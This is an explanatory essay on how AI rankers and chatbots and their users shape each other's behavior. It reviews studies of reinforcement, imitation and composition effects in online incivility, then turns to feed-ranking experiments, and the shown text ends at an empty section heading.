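# How AI systems reinforce human behavior, and how people adapt to them

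## How an AI system can train the people who use it

AI systems learn from records of what people do. The algorithms behind social media feeds learn from clicks and likes, and chatbots learn from human writing and human judgments of their answers. Users also learn from the systems. They find out which posts draw a response and which requests bring a good answer, and many change what they post and how they ask. If developers then train the next version on this changed behavior, the system adapts to habits that the earlier version helped form, and users adapt to the system again.

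*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a feedback loop between people and AI systems. Users' choices supply the training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices are used in the next round of training. The paper calls this coevolution; it is also called co-adaptation. The paper notes that librarians and television advertisements influenced people's choices long before AI did. But AI systems are part of almost everything people do online. They also record each suggestion and what the person did next, and developers can retrain on that record quickly and with little human oversight.

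An AI system and its users can train each other in a three-step loop: the system's output or ranking rewards a person, the person's behavior changes, and the new behavior becomes training data. Any of these steps can be missing. For example, someone may learn to write better requests for a chatbot that its developer never retrains. That person has adapted, but their requests are never used to train the chatbot.

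### The systems in the loop

A ranker is the algorithm that decides which posts or pages a person sees, and in what order. Most rankers work by predicting engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Meta describes the ranker behind Facebook's Feed as a series of steps. The system gathers the posts a user could see, computes signals about them (who posted, how long other people looked, what this user did with similar posts), predicts how the user would react, and combines the predictions into one relevance score that sets the order. X, formerly Twitter, works on much the same plan. In the code that xAI published for X's main feed, a neural network of the type used in chatbots estimates the probability of each kind of engagement, and a post's score is a weighted combination of the estimates, roughly:

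score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Besides measuring engagement, Meta surveys users about whether a post was worth their time and trains models to predict their answers. One of the more than 100 prediction models in Facebook's ranker estimates how likely a user's reaction to a Page's post is to encourage the Page's administrator to share more posts that the user will value. This model predicts reinforcement, the process in which a behavior becomes more frequent because a reward followed it. In this case, the user's reaction rewards the administrator for sharing the post.

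A language model is an AI system trained to produce text, at first by predicting the next word across enormous collections of human writing. A chatbot is a language model that people talk to. Predicting text does not by itself make a model a helpful assistant, so developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare or rate the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model until its answers get higher predicted ratings. Users also learn from the chatbot's answers. Someone who gets a better answer after typing a longer prompt (the request given to a chatbot) has a reason to type a longer one next time.

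### The learning rule

Psychologists have a compact formula for learning from reward, the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain it with a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines pays best. In its shortest form it reads:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the reward a person expects from an action, r is the reward they receive, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the prediction error, or surprise. The person shifts their expectation toward the reward they received by a fraction α of that error.

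Suppose someone expects a sarcastic post to earn 2 likes and it earns 12. With α = 0.1, the surprise of 10 likes raises V by 1, to 3. A second sarcastic post that also earns 12 likes raises V by 0.9, to 3.9. The increases shrink as the expectation approaches 12, and if the posts stop earning likes, V falls by the same rule.

An expectation is not yet a behavior. For that the model needs a choice rule, and Wilson and Collins use a common one called softmax, in which the probability of choosing option k is

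P(k) = exp(βVₖ) / Σ exp(βVᵢ)

The sum runs over all the options, and β measures how closely choices follow expectations. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows, they more consistently choose the option they expect the most from. Suppose our poster can write sarcastically or plainly, expects 2 likes from either, and has a β of 0.2. The chance of sarcasm is then 50%. When V for sarcasm rises to 3, the chance rises to 55%. If plain posts still earn 2 likes, ten sarcastic posts with 12 likes each bring V to about 8.5 and the chance to about 79%, though no single post raises it by more than about 5 percentage points.

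This arithmetic is the same whatever caused the likes. If 2% of viewers like a post, 2 likes correspond to 100 viewers and 12 likes to 600. A ranker can therefore produce the whole surprise by showing the sarcastic post to six times as many people, even if they like it no more than usual.

The rule seems to describe part of what people do online. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) fitted a related rule to more than a million posts by about 4,000 users of Instagram and three forums on fashion and gardening. In their model, people who have been getting likes at a higher rate wait less before posting again, because they would miss out on more likes by waiting. This model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of the Instagram users. The researchers then varied the rate of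 likes on a mock platform with 176 participants, whose posting speed changed as the model predicted.

*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on data from 2,696 Twitter users. The model that combined reward learning and habit fitted best. People posted again sooner after an unusually well-liked post, but they also kept to their own recent pace regardless of likes, especially the most frequent posters. Habit makes the assessor's work harder because a behavior that rewards once built up may persist after the rewards stop. A larger limit is that both studies concern when people post. Turner and colleagues treat every post as the same action, so their result leaves open whether people also learn what to write from likes.

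In one competition, researchers designed reward schedules to train people to favor one of two options. Participants chose between the options 100 times. The rules put 25 one-cent rewards on each side, so neither option was worth more. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes one entry, an algorithm that paid out on the favored side in a regular, slowly widening pattern and broke off the pattern whenever the participant strayed. It placed many of the other side's rewards at moments when the participant was unlikely to choose that side. People picked the favored side about 70% of the time. This bias cost them money, since participants who split their choices roughly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6.

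*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), by the competition's organizers, concludes that reward schedules built on quantitative learning models shaped choices best, whereas Shani-Narkiss and colleagues worked from an informal idea that people like regularity. The two groups disagree about the best method, but not about whether an algorithm can shift choices through the timing of rewards, at least when people choose between two buttons for a few cents. A social feed is much more complicated, and the developers of its ranking algorithm may not be trying to bias anyone.

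### Four changes that look alike in data

Reinforcement could make posts on a platform angrier over a year. Each person's change would then depend on the rewards their own posts had received. People would get angrier if their angry posts drew likes, but not if those posts went unseen.

People copy the tone they find around them even without a reward, so a newcomer can pick it up before posting anything. An AI system may still be partly responsible, because a ranker selects which posts people see. But if exposure caused the trend, hiding the like counts would do little to reverse it.

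People also deliberately adjust to rules they know. X released its ranking code on January 20, 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land, and the same day PiunikaWeb (2026) published tips based on the code for reaching more readers. The article said that stuffing posts with hashtags would no longer do much. A user who reads this and drops the hashtags has changed their behavior before any likes could reinforce the change. Timing therefore helps distinguish the two processes, since reinforcement builds up post by post, while deliberate adjustment tends to happen suddenly when the news gets out. Meta purposely publishes less about the signals it uses to detect problematic content so that bad actors cannot adjust to them.

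Last, there are composition effects, in which a group's average moves because of who is in the group. Take 100 chatbot users who write 10 words per prompt. A year later they write 10.5, a rise of 5%. In the meantime 100 newcomers have joined, and they write 19.5. The new average is

(100 × 10.5 + 100 × 19.5) / 200 = 15 words,

which is 50% above the old one. Of the 5-word rise, the original users' own change accounts for half a word and the newcomers for the other 4.5. A headline that users now write prompts half as long again would be correct about the average and wrong by a factor of ten about the people.

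When the mix of users changes, the overall average can even move in the opposite direction from the averages within each group. In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016) studied more than a billion comments on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on one another's contributions. Between 2008 and 2014, the average comment became about 14% shorter. Yet users who joined in 2008 were writing comments about 16% longer by the end, and every yearly cohort with more than one year of data ended up writing longer comments than it did at first. The overall average fell because later cohorts wrote shorter comments and were far more numerous.

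The falling line on the chart reflects a composition effect, because newcomers wrote less than earlier users. Barbosa and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. New users may copy the length of the comments they find on arrival, which would be imitation. Or people who write many short comments may earn higher vote-based reputation scores on Reddit than people who write a few long ones, which would make it reinforcement, or strategy if the users had worked that out.

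The developer's remedy depends on which of these is at work. If likes are reinforcing anger, changing what the system rewards should help. If people are copying what they see, the developer has to change what the ranker shows. If they are following a published rule, rewriting it may be enough. If the cause is purely a composition effect, the system has not changed anyone, so a remedy aimed at changed users would not help.

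### Four questions, in order

To tell whether behavior changed, an assessor has to measure it the same way throughout. If a platform replaces the classifier that scores posts for rudeness, the scores can jump overnight with no change in the posts. A flat average can also hide a change in behavior. On Reddit, a somewhat smaller influx of terse newcomers could have offset the longer comments of longtime users, leaving the average comment length flat.

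To find out whether the same people changed, an assessor follows individual accounts over time and tracks who leaves as well as who joins. Barbosa and colleagues found that Reddit users who had been on the site longer posted more on average because less active members had left. Those who stayed had posted more from the start, so the higher average was not evidence of learning. Pooling sessions of different lengths can also create a misleading trend. In an example from *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017), the time users spend on each item in a feed decreases as a session goes on when sessions of equal length are compared. It seems to increase when all sessions are pooled, because only long sessions contribute late items. The paper recommends splitting the data into subgroups and checking whether the trend persists.

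The clearest way to test whether an AI system changed its users' behavior is an experiment that randomly assigns them different recommendations. But as Pedreschi and colleagues point out, this requires access to a platform's users and its ranker, which outsiders seldom have. Observational studies can cover far more people but have trouble ruling out other causes. Even in a good experiment, *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) notes, it is difficult to keep the treated users and the control group from interacting. If a ranker makes some users angrier and their friends in the control group copy them, the measured difference between the groups will understate the ranker's effect. Assessors should also specify which part of the system they are testing. People liked one another's posts in chronological feeds too, so evidence that likes reinforce a behavior does not show that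 a ranker does.

Changes in how people use a chatbot can feed back into its training. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in force in May 2025, and found that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. OpenAI has also described an update to ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to training as a reward signal. Changes in who uses a chatbot can affect training in the same ways. If newcomers' long prompts fill the training data, the next model will fit a different group of users, even if no one has changed how they write prompts.

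Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation by Ensign and colleagues of a closed loop in predictive policing. The system sends officers to the districts where it forecasts the most crime. The officers find crime where they are, their reports go back into the system, and it sends still more officers to the same places. In the long run, the simulated pattern of crime no longer resembles the historical one. To correct this, Ensign and colleagues made deployment to a district less likely as the crimes discovered there entered the data.

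The records needed to detect such a drift on real platforms are mostly missing. Available data usually show what users chose but not what the system had recommended beforehand, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. Pedreschi and colleagues ask for data on each turn of the loop: what the system recommended, how users reacted, and how the developer retrained on those reactions. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* calls for a new measurement each time a developer retrains the system. Without the retraining record, an assessor can establish that people adapted to a system and that its developer trains on their data, but not whether the adapted behavior changed the next version.

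## Checking whether likes and shares made people less civil

Members of the US Congress wrote ruder tweets in 2019 than in 2009, and rude tweets drew more likes and retweets than polite ones. Reinforcement may connect these two facts, with politicians learning that rude tweets got a bigger response and so writing more of them. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues tested this idea in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (2022), using almost 1.3 million original tweets from the accounts of 841 people who served in Congress during those years.

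The researchers defined incivility as impolite language that observers typically find rude or disrespectful. They measured it with Perspective, a Google classifier whose toxicity score estimates, from 0 to 100, the probability that a reader would find a text rude or disrespectful. The average score of congressional tweets rose 23%, from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019. In a sample of about a million tweets from the general US public, the average rose 28%, from 21.1 to 27.0.

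If the congressional scores are read as probabilities, about 12 in 100 readers would have found a typical tweet rude in 2009, and 14 or 15 in 2019. The increase is real but small, and it sounds larger as 23% than as 2.7 points out of 100. *American politicians are becoming increasingly rude and disrespectful on Twitter* (Warren, 2022), a summary for the British Psychological Society, also describes the tweets as still fairly civil at the end of the decade.

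### Did the same politicians change?

Average incivility in Congress could have risen without any member changing, if elections replaced members with ruder ones. Missing data could also have exaggerated the rise. Twitter's interface supplied at most 3,240 tweets per account, so the data lack older tweets from the politicians who tweeted most. Those politicians were also slightly ruder than the rest, so leaving out their early tweets makes the early years look more polite than they were.

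Frimer and colleagues handled both problems by fitting the trend in several ways. A single line through all the tweets rises by 0.332 points a year. Their second model gives each politician a separate baseline. Suppose a member who always scores 10 loses her seat to one who always scores 16. The single line would rise, but the second model would show no trend because neither person changed. With separate baselines, the estimated trend is 0.231 points a year. Two further models, which also allow for differences between sessions of Congress, give a trend of about 0.25.

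After allowing for who was tweeting, 70% to 76% of the trend remains. Changes in the make-up of Congress, together with the gaps in the data, may explain a quarter or more of the increase, but not all of it. Warren told readers that changes in make-up could not explain the increase. The presidents' accounts show both the effect of a new person tweeting and a change within one account. Barack Obama's tweets averaged 13.4 with no trend, while Donald Trump's averaged 18.8 in 2017 and climbed to 23.0 by 2019.

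When Frimer and colleagues added each year's average public score to the second model, the congressional trend fell only slightly, from 0.231 to 0.220, so the politicians were not simply following the public. The public trend is harder to interpret because the researchers did not track the same people from year to year. It also depends on the method. A straight line fitted to all the public tweets rises by less than 2 points in ten years, although the yearly averages for 2009 and 2019 are almost 6 points apart.

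Changes in the age, gender, race or partisanship of Congress did not account for the rise either. Tweets to or about Trump explain part of it. Incivility rose most among liberal Democrats, mainly because of how they reacted to him. Politicians can become angrier because an opponent provokes them, even if likes play no part.

Frimer and colleagues also scored speeches on the floor of Congress from 1995 to 2020 and presidential debates from 1976 to 2016. Incivility in these settings stayed flat or fell, so American politicians did not become ruder everywhere. This does not show that likes were the cause of the rise on Twitter. The researchers point out that people may feel freer to insult someone who is not in the room. But politicians on Twitter were just as far from their targets in 2009, so distance better explains why they would be ruder there than why their rudeness would increase over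 time.

### What the likes and retweets add

According to the curves that Frimer and colleagues fitted, a tweet with the maximum incivility score of 100 would get 10 times as many retweets and 8 times as many likes as a tweet with a score of 0. Hardly any tweets score near 100, since the average is about 13 and the standard deviation about 10. A more realistic difference of 10 points corresponds to about 26% more retweets on the same curve. The increase in retweets associated with 10 extra points grew from about 7% in 2009 to about 31% in 2019.

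A mediation analysis tests whether a third variable can account for the link between two others, in this case whether people's reactions to uncivil tweets can account for the link between time and incivility. Controlling for the growing reaction, as measured by likes, reduced the time trend by 74%, and controlling for it as measured by retweets eliminated the trend. None of the demographic or political variables accounted for nearly as much of the trend.

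These figures don't measure how much of the rise in incivility reinforcement caused. When two quantities both rise for ten years, adjusting for one can remove some of the other's trend, regardless of what caused either. For example, growing partisan anger could have led followers to share more insults and politicians to write more of them.

Frimer and colleagues therefore looked at the order of events within each account. One variable is said to Granger-cause another if its past values improve a forecast of the other, beyond what the other's own past already predicts. Their equation was:

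future incivility = a × past incivility + b × past reward for incivility + error

Past and future each cover 50 tweets. The reward is the slope of likes against incivility, or how many more likes the ruder tweets got than the politer ones. Suppose a senator's last 50 tweets have an average incivility score of 14 in both March and June. In March her rude tweets got no more likes than her polite ones, but in June they got several times as many. If b is positive, the equation predicts ruder tweets after June than after March.

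The coefficient was clearly positive, at 3.51 for likes and 4.34 for retweets, and windows of 30 or 80 tweets gave similar results. This is better evidence than the mediation analysis because a slow trend shared by all politicians cannot easily produce it. However, an event that affects followers first still could. For example, a scandal in June might make a senator's followers eager for angry tweets at once and make the senator angrier over the following weeks. The coefficients also don't directly show how much of the ten-year rise in incivility is due to likes and retweets.

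More likes may not have meant more approval. When Frimer and colleagues showed tweets to people outside Twitter, the tweets with more likes got worse evaluations. They attribute this to audience size. If 10,000 people see a rude tweet and 1% like it, it gets 100 likes, while a polite tweet that 4% of 1,000 viewers like gets 40. People retweeted rude tweets for entertainment, and each retweet brought new viewers. A politician who treated the like count as a measure of approval would have wrongly concluded that people preferred rude tweets. Displaying likes as a share of views might correct this, but Frimer and colleagues did not test it.

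### Separating reinforcement from imitation

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied ordinary users and a narrower behavior, the expression of moral outrage, which they define as responding to a perceived moral violation with feelings such as anger or disgust and with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a classifier to recognize it and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users who had tweeted about either Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court or the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines flight.

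Brady and colleagues tested whether users expressed more outrage the day after their outraged tweets got more likes and shares. They controlled for each user's outrage over the previous week, the feedback on their other tweets, and how much they tweeted. Doubling the feedback, such as from a user's usual 5 likes and shares per tweet to 10 for an outraged one, predicted 2–3% more outrage the next day.

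Two further results fit the learning rule. Feedback above the previous week's average, a positive surprise, predicted more outrage. The effect was smaller in users with a longer history of tweeting, who had had more time to learn what to expect. Disappointing feedback had no consistent effect, perhaps because people notice likes more readily than a lack of them.

Users whose networks were more ideologically extreme expressed more outrage, whatever their own ideology, and responded less to feedback. They may have copied the people around them, but the Twitter data cannot rule out that people who enjoy outrage choose to connect with others who express it.

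To separate these processes, Brady and colleagues ran two experiments on a mock version of Twitter, with 120 participants in each. Half the participants scrolled through 12 tweets, nine of which expressed outrage, and the other half saw only neutral ones. Everyone then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and received likes after each choice. Participants made the first choice before receiving any likes of their own, so it showed what they had picked up from the feed. Changes over the later rounds showed what they learned from the likes.

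Participants learned from both the tone of their feed and the likes they received. In the first experiment, those who had seen an outraged feed started by choosing outraged tweets at odds of about 5 to 1, while those who had seen a neutral feed preferred neutral tweets at 1.7 to 1. Outraged tweets earned more likes in both groups, and the odds of choosing them rose by about 10% per round after a neutral feed and 4% after an outraged one. People who had already copied their feed's tone had less to learn from likes. In the second experiment, the neutral-feed group earned more likes for neutral tweets, and their odds of choosing them rose by about 6% per round, so likes can also encourage restraint.

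Random assignment makes this the clearest evidence that likes can change what people choose to post. But the setting favored learning, because the participants, all liberals, were told to learn what their new network preferred, and likes counted toward a possible bonus. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of likes from imitation. The outraged tweets in the feed displayed about 250 likes each and the neutral ones about 25, so a participant's first choice could reflect the common tone or the likes other people got for it.

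Research by Lindström and colleagues on when people post bears on how far such results apply to politicians. In their experiment, participants waited about 11% longer between posts when each post earned 0–9 likes than when it earned 10–19. But participants with more Instagram followers reacted less, and in the Instagram data each like also seemed to matter less to users with larger followings. Brady and colleagues suggest that feedback could affect political leaders more than ordinary users, because a single outraged tweet can bring a leader far more than double the usual response. The first effect would make a member of Congress less sensitive to feedback and the second more sensitive, and the studies of ordinary users do not show which is stronger.

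### The evidence from Parler

Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, analyzed 110 million messages that 4 million people wrote on Parler, a lightly moderated social network popular with American conservatives. According to the theory, people post hate to win approval, so more upvotes on a hateful message should lead to more hate. The researchers counted a message as hateful if it contained any of 1,598 slurs and similar terms, and scored toxicity with a separate classifier.

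The table shows what followed when people got more upvotes than usual for their own hateful messages. An odds ratio below 1 means the next message was less likely to be hateful or toxic.

| Period after the upvotes | Hate in posts | Hate in comments | Toxicity in posts | Toxicity in comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next message | Less (odds ratio 0.96) | Very slightly less (1.00 after rounding) | No clear link (0.99) | Less (0.98) |
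| Next week | More | More | No clear link | More |
| Next month | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link | More |
| Next three months | No clear link | Less | No clear link | No clear link |
| Next six months | No clear link | Less | No clear link | No clear link |

If approval simply reinforced behavior, most of these cells should read "more". Markowitz and Taylor suggest that upvotes take time to arrive, so people often write their next message before seeing them but have seen the total by the following week. This would explain the difference between the first two rows, but the data do not record when anyone saw an upvote. It also doesn't explain the third column, which covers posts to followers. These posts are the closest match to the tweets that Frimer and colleagues studied, and upvotes on hateful ones did not predict the toxicity of later posts over any period.

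Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted as reward. In the softmax rule, choices depend on the difference between expected rewards, so if all of a user's posts become more popular, hateful posts gain no advantage. Frimer and colleagues measured the advantage of rude tweets over polite ones, and Brady and colleagues controlled for feedback on other tweets. Markowitz and Taylor counted only the upvotes on hateful messages, so their measure doesn't distinguish a reward for hate from a rise in general popularity.

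Other results are also mixed. Markowitz and Taylor describe a study of Gab, a similar network, in which Yang and colleagues found no link between likes on hateful posts and the toxicity of the same users' later posts. They also describe a study by Rosen and Walther in which likes on anti-Muslim and anti-Jewish messages on X were followed by more hate. Parler users could downvote comments but not posts. Over periods of a week or more, upvotes predicted later hate less strongly when the hateful comments had also drawn more downvotes. The effect was very small, but it gives some support to letting users express disapproval.

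### Longer records and a limit to the reward

Toxic comments were about as common on Usenet, which had no like button, as on Twitter, which suggests that like counts are not the main source of online incivility. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) compared about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years. The oldest platform was Usenet, a discussion system that dates from 1979. Between 5% and 9% of its comments were toxic, depending on the topic, compared with 7% or 8% on Twitter. On nearly every platform and topic, longer conversations were more toxic than short ones, but toxicity did not build up as a conversation went on.

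Avalle and colleagues conclude that human behavior plays a large part in these patterns, whatever the platform. This suggests that likes are not a necessary cause of incivility. It is weaker evidence on whether likes made incivility worse, because the comparison does not follow individuals, and the people who argued on Usenet in 1995 were not representative of those who argued on Twitter in 2020.

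In *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) followed individual users through about 123 million Reddit comments and as many edits to the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Before about 2013, users of both sites tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, but after that they tended to become more toxic. Wikipedia's discussion pages had no count of likes comparable to Reddit's votes on comments, so the reversal there suggests that something besides likes was making people less civil in the same years, although it was visible only among Wikipedia's less active editors.

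Blumer and Kleinberg also found that the most prolific Reddit users were the most toxic. These users were already more toxic than others in their first comment, so the pattern is not good evidence that practice and reward made them toxic.

The reward for incivility also has limits. In *The Politics Attention Makes*, Törnberg (2026) trained language models to predict a post's likes and shares from its text, after adjusting for the author's followers and the time of posting. On X, the predicted total rose with toxicity up to a score of about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, then fell. On the rival network Bluesky, it peaked at about 0.31. The 1% of X posts with the highest predicted totals were less toxic than the typical post. In Avalle and colleagues' data, likes never increased with toxicity beyond a score of 0.6.

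These findings cast doubt on the claim that the rudest possible tweet gets 8 times as many likes as the most polite one. Frimer and colleagues fitted a curve that could only rise or only fall, so it could not show a peak. The average congressional tweet in 2019 scored 14.5 out of 100 for incivility, which is already about where Törnberg's curve for X turns down. If the same curve had applied to politicians then, many of them would have gained little from being ruder, whereas Frimer and colleagues expected incivility to keep rising.

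However, Törnberg's data for X cover all kinds of posts from 2023 to 2025, and the peak applies to likes and shares combined. When shares are counted separately, among X posts without links, insulting posts were shared more and respectful or nuanced posts were shared less. A politician who wants reach more than likes may still have a reason to be rude. Törnberg did not measure whether anyone responded to this incentive.

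### What a toxicity score measures

Frimer and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human ratings and found a correlation of .63, which means the scores account for about 40% of the variation in the ratings (.63 squared). A single score is therefore a poor guide to how civil a single tweet is. Averages over hundreds of thousands of tweets are much more reliable, provided that the errors are random and do not drift from year to year.

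Perspective estimates how rude a tweet's wording will seem, so accusations that differ greatly in seriousness can get nearly the same score. In two of the researchers' own examples, a 2009 tweet that mocked a congressman for having the worst attendance in his state's delegation scored 45.1, and a 2019 tweet that accused a governor of proudly endorsing infanticide scored 47.6.

If members of Congress tweeted more about violence or racism in 2019 than in 2009, the harsh words used to discuss those subjects could have raised their incivility scores even if they had not become less civil. Three other measures, covering hate speech, uncivil words and swearing, generally rose too, but they also depend on vocabulary. A stronger check would be to have people rate tweets on the same subjects from both years without knowing the dates.

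Changes to the classifier are another source of drift, and Blumer and Kleinberg note that Google updates Perspective regularly. But Frimer and colleagues sent it one text per second. At that rate, 1.3 million tweets take about 15 days, so updates are unlikely to have created their ten-year trend.

Avalle and colleagues note that classifiers also get little of a conversation's context, miss in-jokes and indirect allusions, and learn from raters whose sense of what is toxic may differ from other groups'. In Frimer and colleagues' check, Perspective's scores matched Democrats' ratings somewhat better (.65) than Republicans' (.58). Adaptation makes the problem worse, because if users learn to insult people in ways a classifier misses, their scores will improve even though they are no more civil.

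The studies also measure different things, since outrage and rudeness don't always occur together. Brady and colleagues' outrage classifier labeled 75% of tweets correctly. Markowitz and Taylor counted Parler messages as hateful if they contained a listed term. When they had a language model rate messages for hate from 1 to 6, where 2 means mildly derogatory, those messages averaged only 2.4 and the rest averaged 1.5, so many of the messages counted as hateful were probably not very hateful. Errors of this kind tend to make real links harder to detect, so the weak results from Parler are less decisive than 110 million messages might suggest.

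### How much of the rise reinforcement can explain

Reinforcement from likes and shares can explain at most about three-quarters of the trend in Congress, the part that remains when each politician has a separate baseline. That part includes the effects of everything that changed individual politicians, including imitation, deliberate strategy and anger at Trump, so reinforcement's own share must be smaller unless those other causes had no effect.

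Combining two of the studies gives a rough lower estimate. In the curves from Frimer and colleagues, a tweet with a toxicity score of 45 got about 1.3 times as many retweets as one scoring 7 in 2009 and about 2.8 times as many in 2019, so the advantage of a clearly rude tweet slightly more than doubled. According to Brady and colleagues, doubling the feedback on outrage predicts 2–3% more of it the next day. Toxicity within politicians' own accounts rose by about 16–17%. A one-day effect of this size would explain less than a fifth of that rise, though the comparison is loose because outrage and toxicity are different measures.

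The total effect could be larger if it builds up over time. Under the learning rule with a learning rate of 0.1, the full adjustment to a reward that stays high would be about ten times the first step, or 20–30%, enough to account for the whole rise. However, none of these studies estimated a learning rate for tone, and most of the positive links on Parler disappeared within a month, which suggests the effect doesn't build up much.

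Reinforcement probably made some politicians less civil, but the evidence does not show that it caused most of the rise in incivility. The experiments show that likes can change what people choose to post, and the Granger analysis is consistent with the same process in Congress. The reactions to Trump, the similar change on Wikipedia and the small effects among ordinary users are evidence against reinforcement being the main cause.

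A better estimate would need a months-long experiment on a real platform. Brady and colleagues warn that secretly manipulating people's feedback to change their moral and political behavior would be unethical, and propose recruiting users who agree to take part. A platform could hide the like counts of a random half of these volunteers, leave their feeds alone, and compare how each group's tone changes. Experiments that randomly change the feeds measure the effect of the ranking algorithm instead.

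## Checking what the ranking algorithm itself contributes

To isolate the ranking algorithm's effect, researchers randomly assign users to different feeds. With enough users, the groups start out alike on average in politics, temperament and everything else, so a later difference too large to be due to chance comes from the feeds.

That difference may be in what people see, what they believe, or what they post and share. A ranker that doubles the number of angry posts in a feed changes what its users see, but it may not change what they believe or do.

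In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from accounts they follow, and an algorithmic one, which reorders those posts and adds others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid active US users to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. The researchers tested the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and of turning it off among the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic one. They compared people by their assigned feed, whether or not they kept to it. About 85% said they mostly did, so the results slightly understate the effect of actually switching.

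Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a TikTok-like Indian platform, which the paper calls TipTop. The platform replaced personalized recommendations with random posts for 2 million randomly chosen users, while 6 million others kept the usual ranking algorithm.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested new rankers instead of removing an old one. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X during the six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of five alternatives:

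- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and moved down insults and outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
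- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible and politically varied news sources.

### What people see

Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological one, so people who imitate what they see in the algorithmic feed are imitating far more popular posts. Political activists supplied 27% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 22% in the chronological one, while news organizations supplied 11% and 27%, respectively. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%.

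Compared with a random feed, TipTop's usual ranker showed more toxic political posts to people who engaged with them and fewer to people who didn't. To estimate exposure to attacks on India's Muslim minority, Kalra counted posts that TipTop classed as political and Perspective scored as toxic. Control users saw 19 of these a month on average, and users with random feeds saw 27% fewer. Random feeds cut the number by 49%, from 38 a month to about 19, among people who had previously seen the most toxic posts, but raised it from 10 to 13 among those who had seen the fewest.

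A ranker can also promote posts that conflict with what users say matters to them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 US users of X with the values expressed in their feeds. The researchers used a language model to detect which of 19 basic values, including caring, tradition and the preservation of nature, each post expressed. They then measured which values X's algorithm promoted when it selected posts from the accounts a person followed.

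The researchers compared the two rankings of values using a correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 and 0.04, respectively. The conflict between people's values and those the algorithm promoted was therefore modest on average and found mostly among Democrats.

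Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to showed almost no match, and for Democrats a slight mismatch. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. An angry reply to a political opponent could therefore bring more posts from opponents, and then more angry replies. However, the data on participants' own engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people. Replies were 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65. The study also didn't randomly change anyone's feeds, and the researchers say their explanation still needs a causal test.

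X may have since weakened this loop. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that the ranker no longer favored replies in this way. X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and he said this cut "ragebait" to about a tenth of its previous level.

Abstract values may be a poor guide to what someone wants to read, but two studies that examined feed preferences more directly support the same conclusion. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users only slightly preferred the tweets selected by the engagement-based ranker to those in a chronological feed, and they liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025),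 participants chose the values by which to rank their own feeds, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based one. Neither result shows that the ranker changed anyone's values, since people can dislike what a feed shows them without being changed by it.

### What people believe

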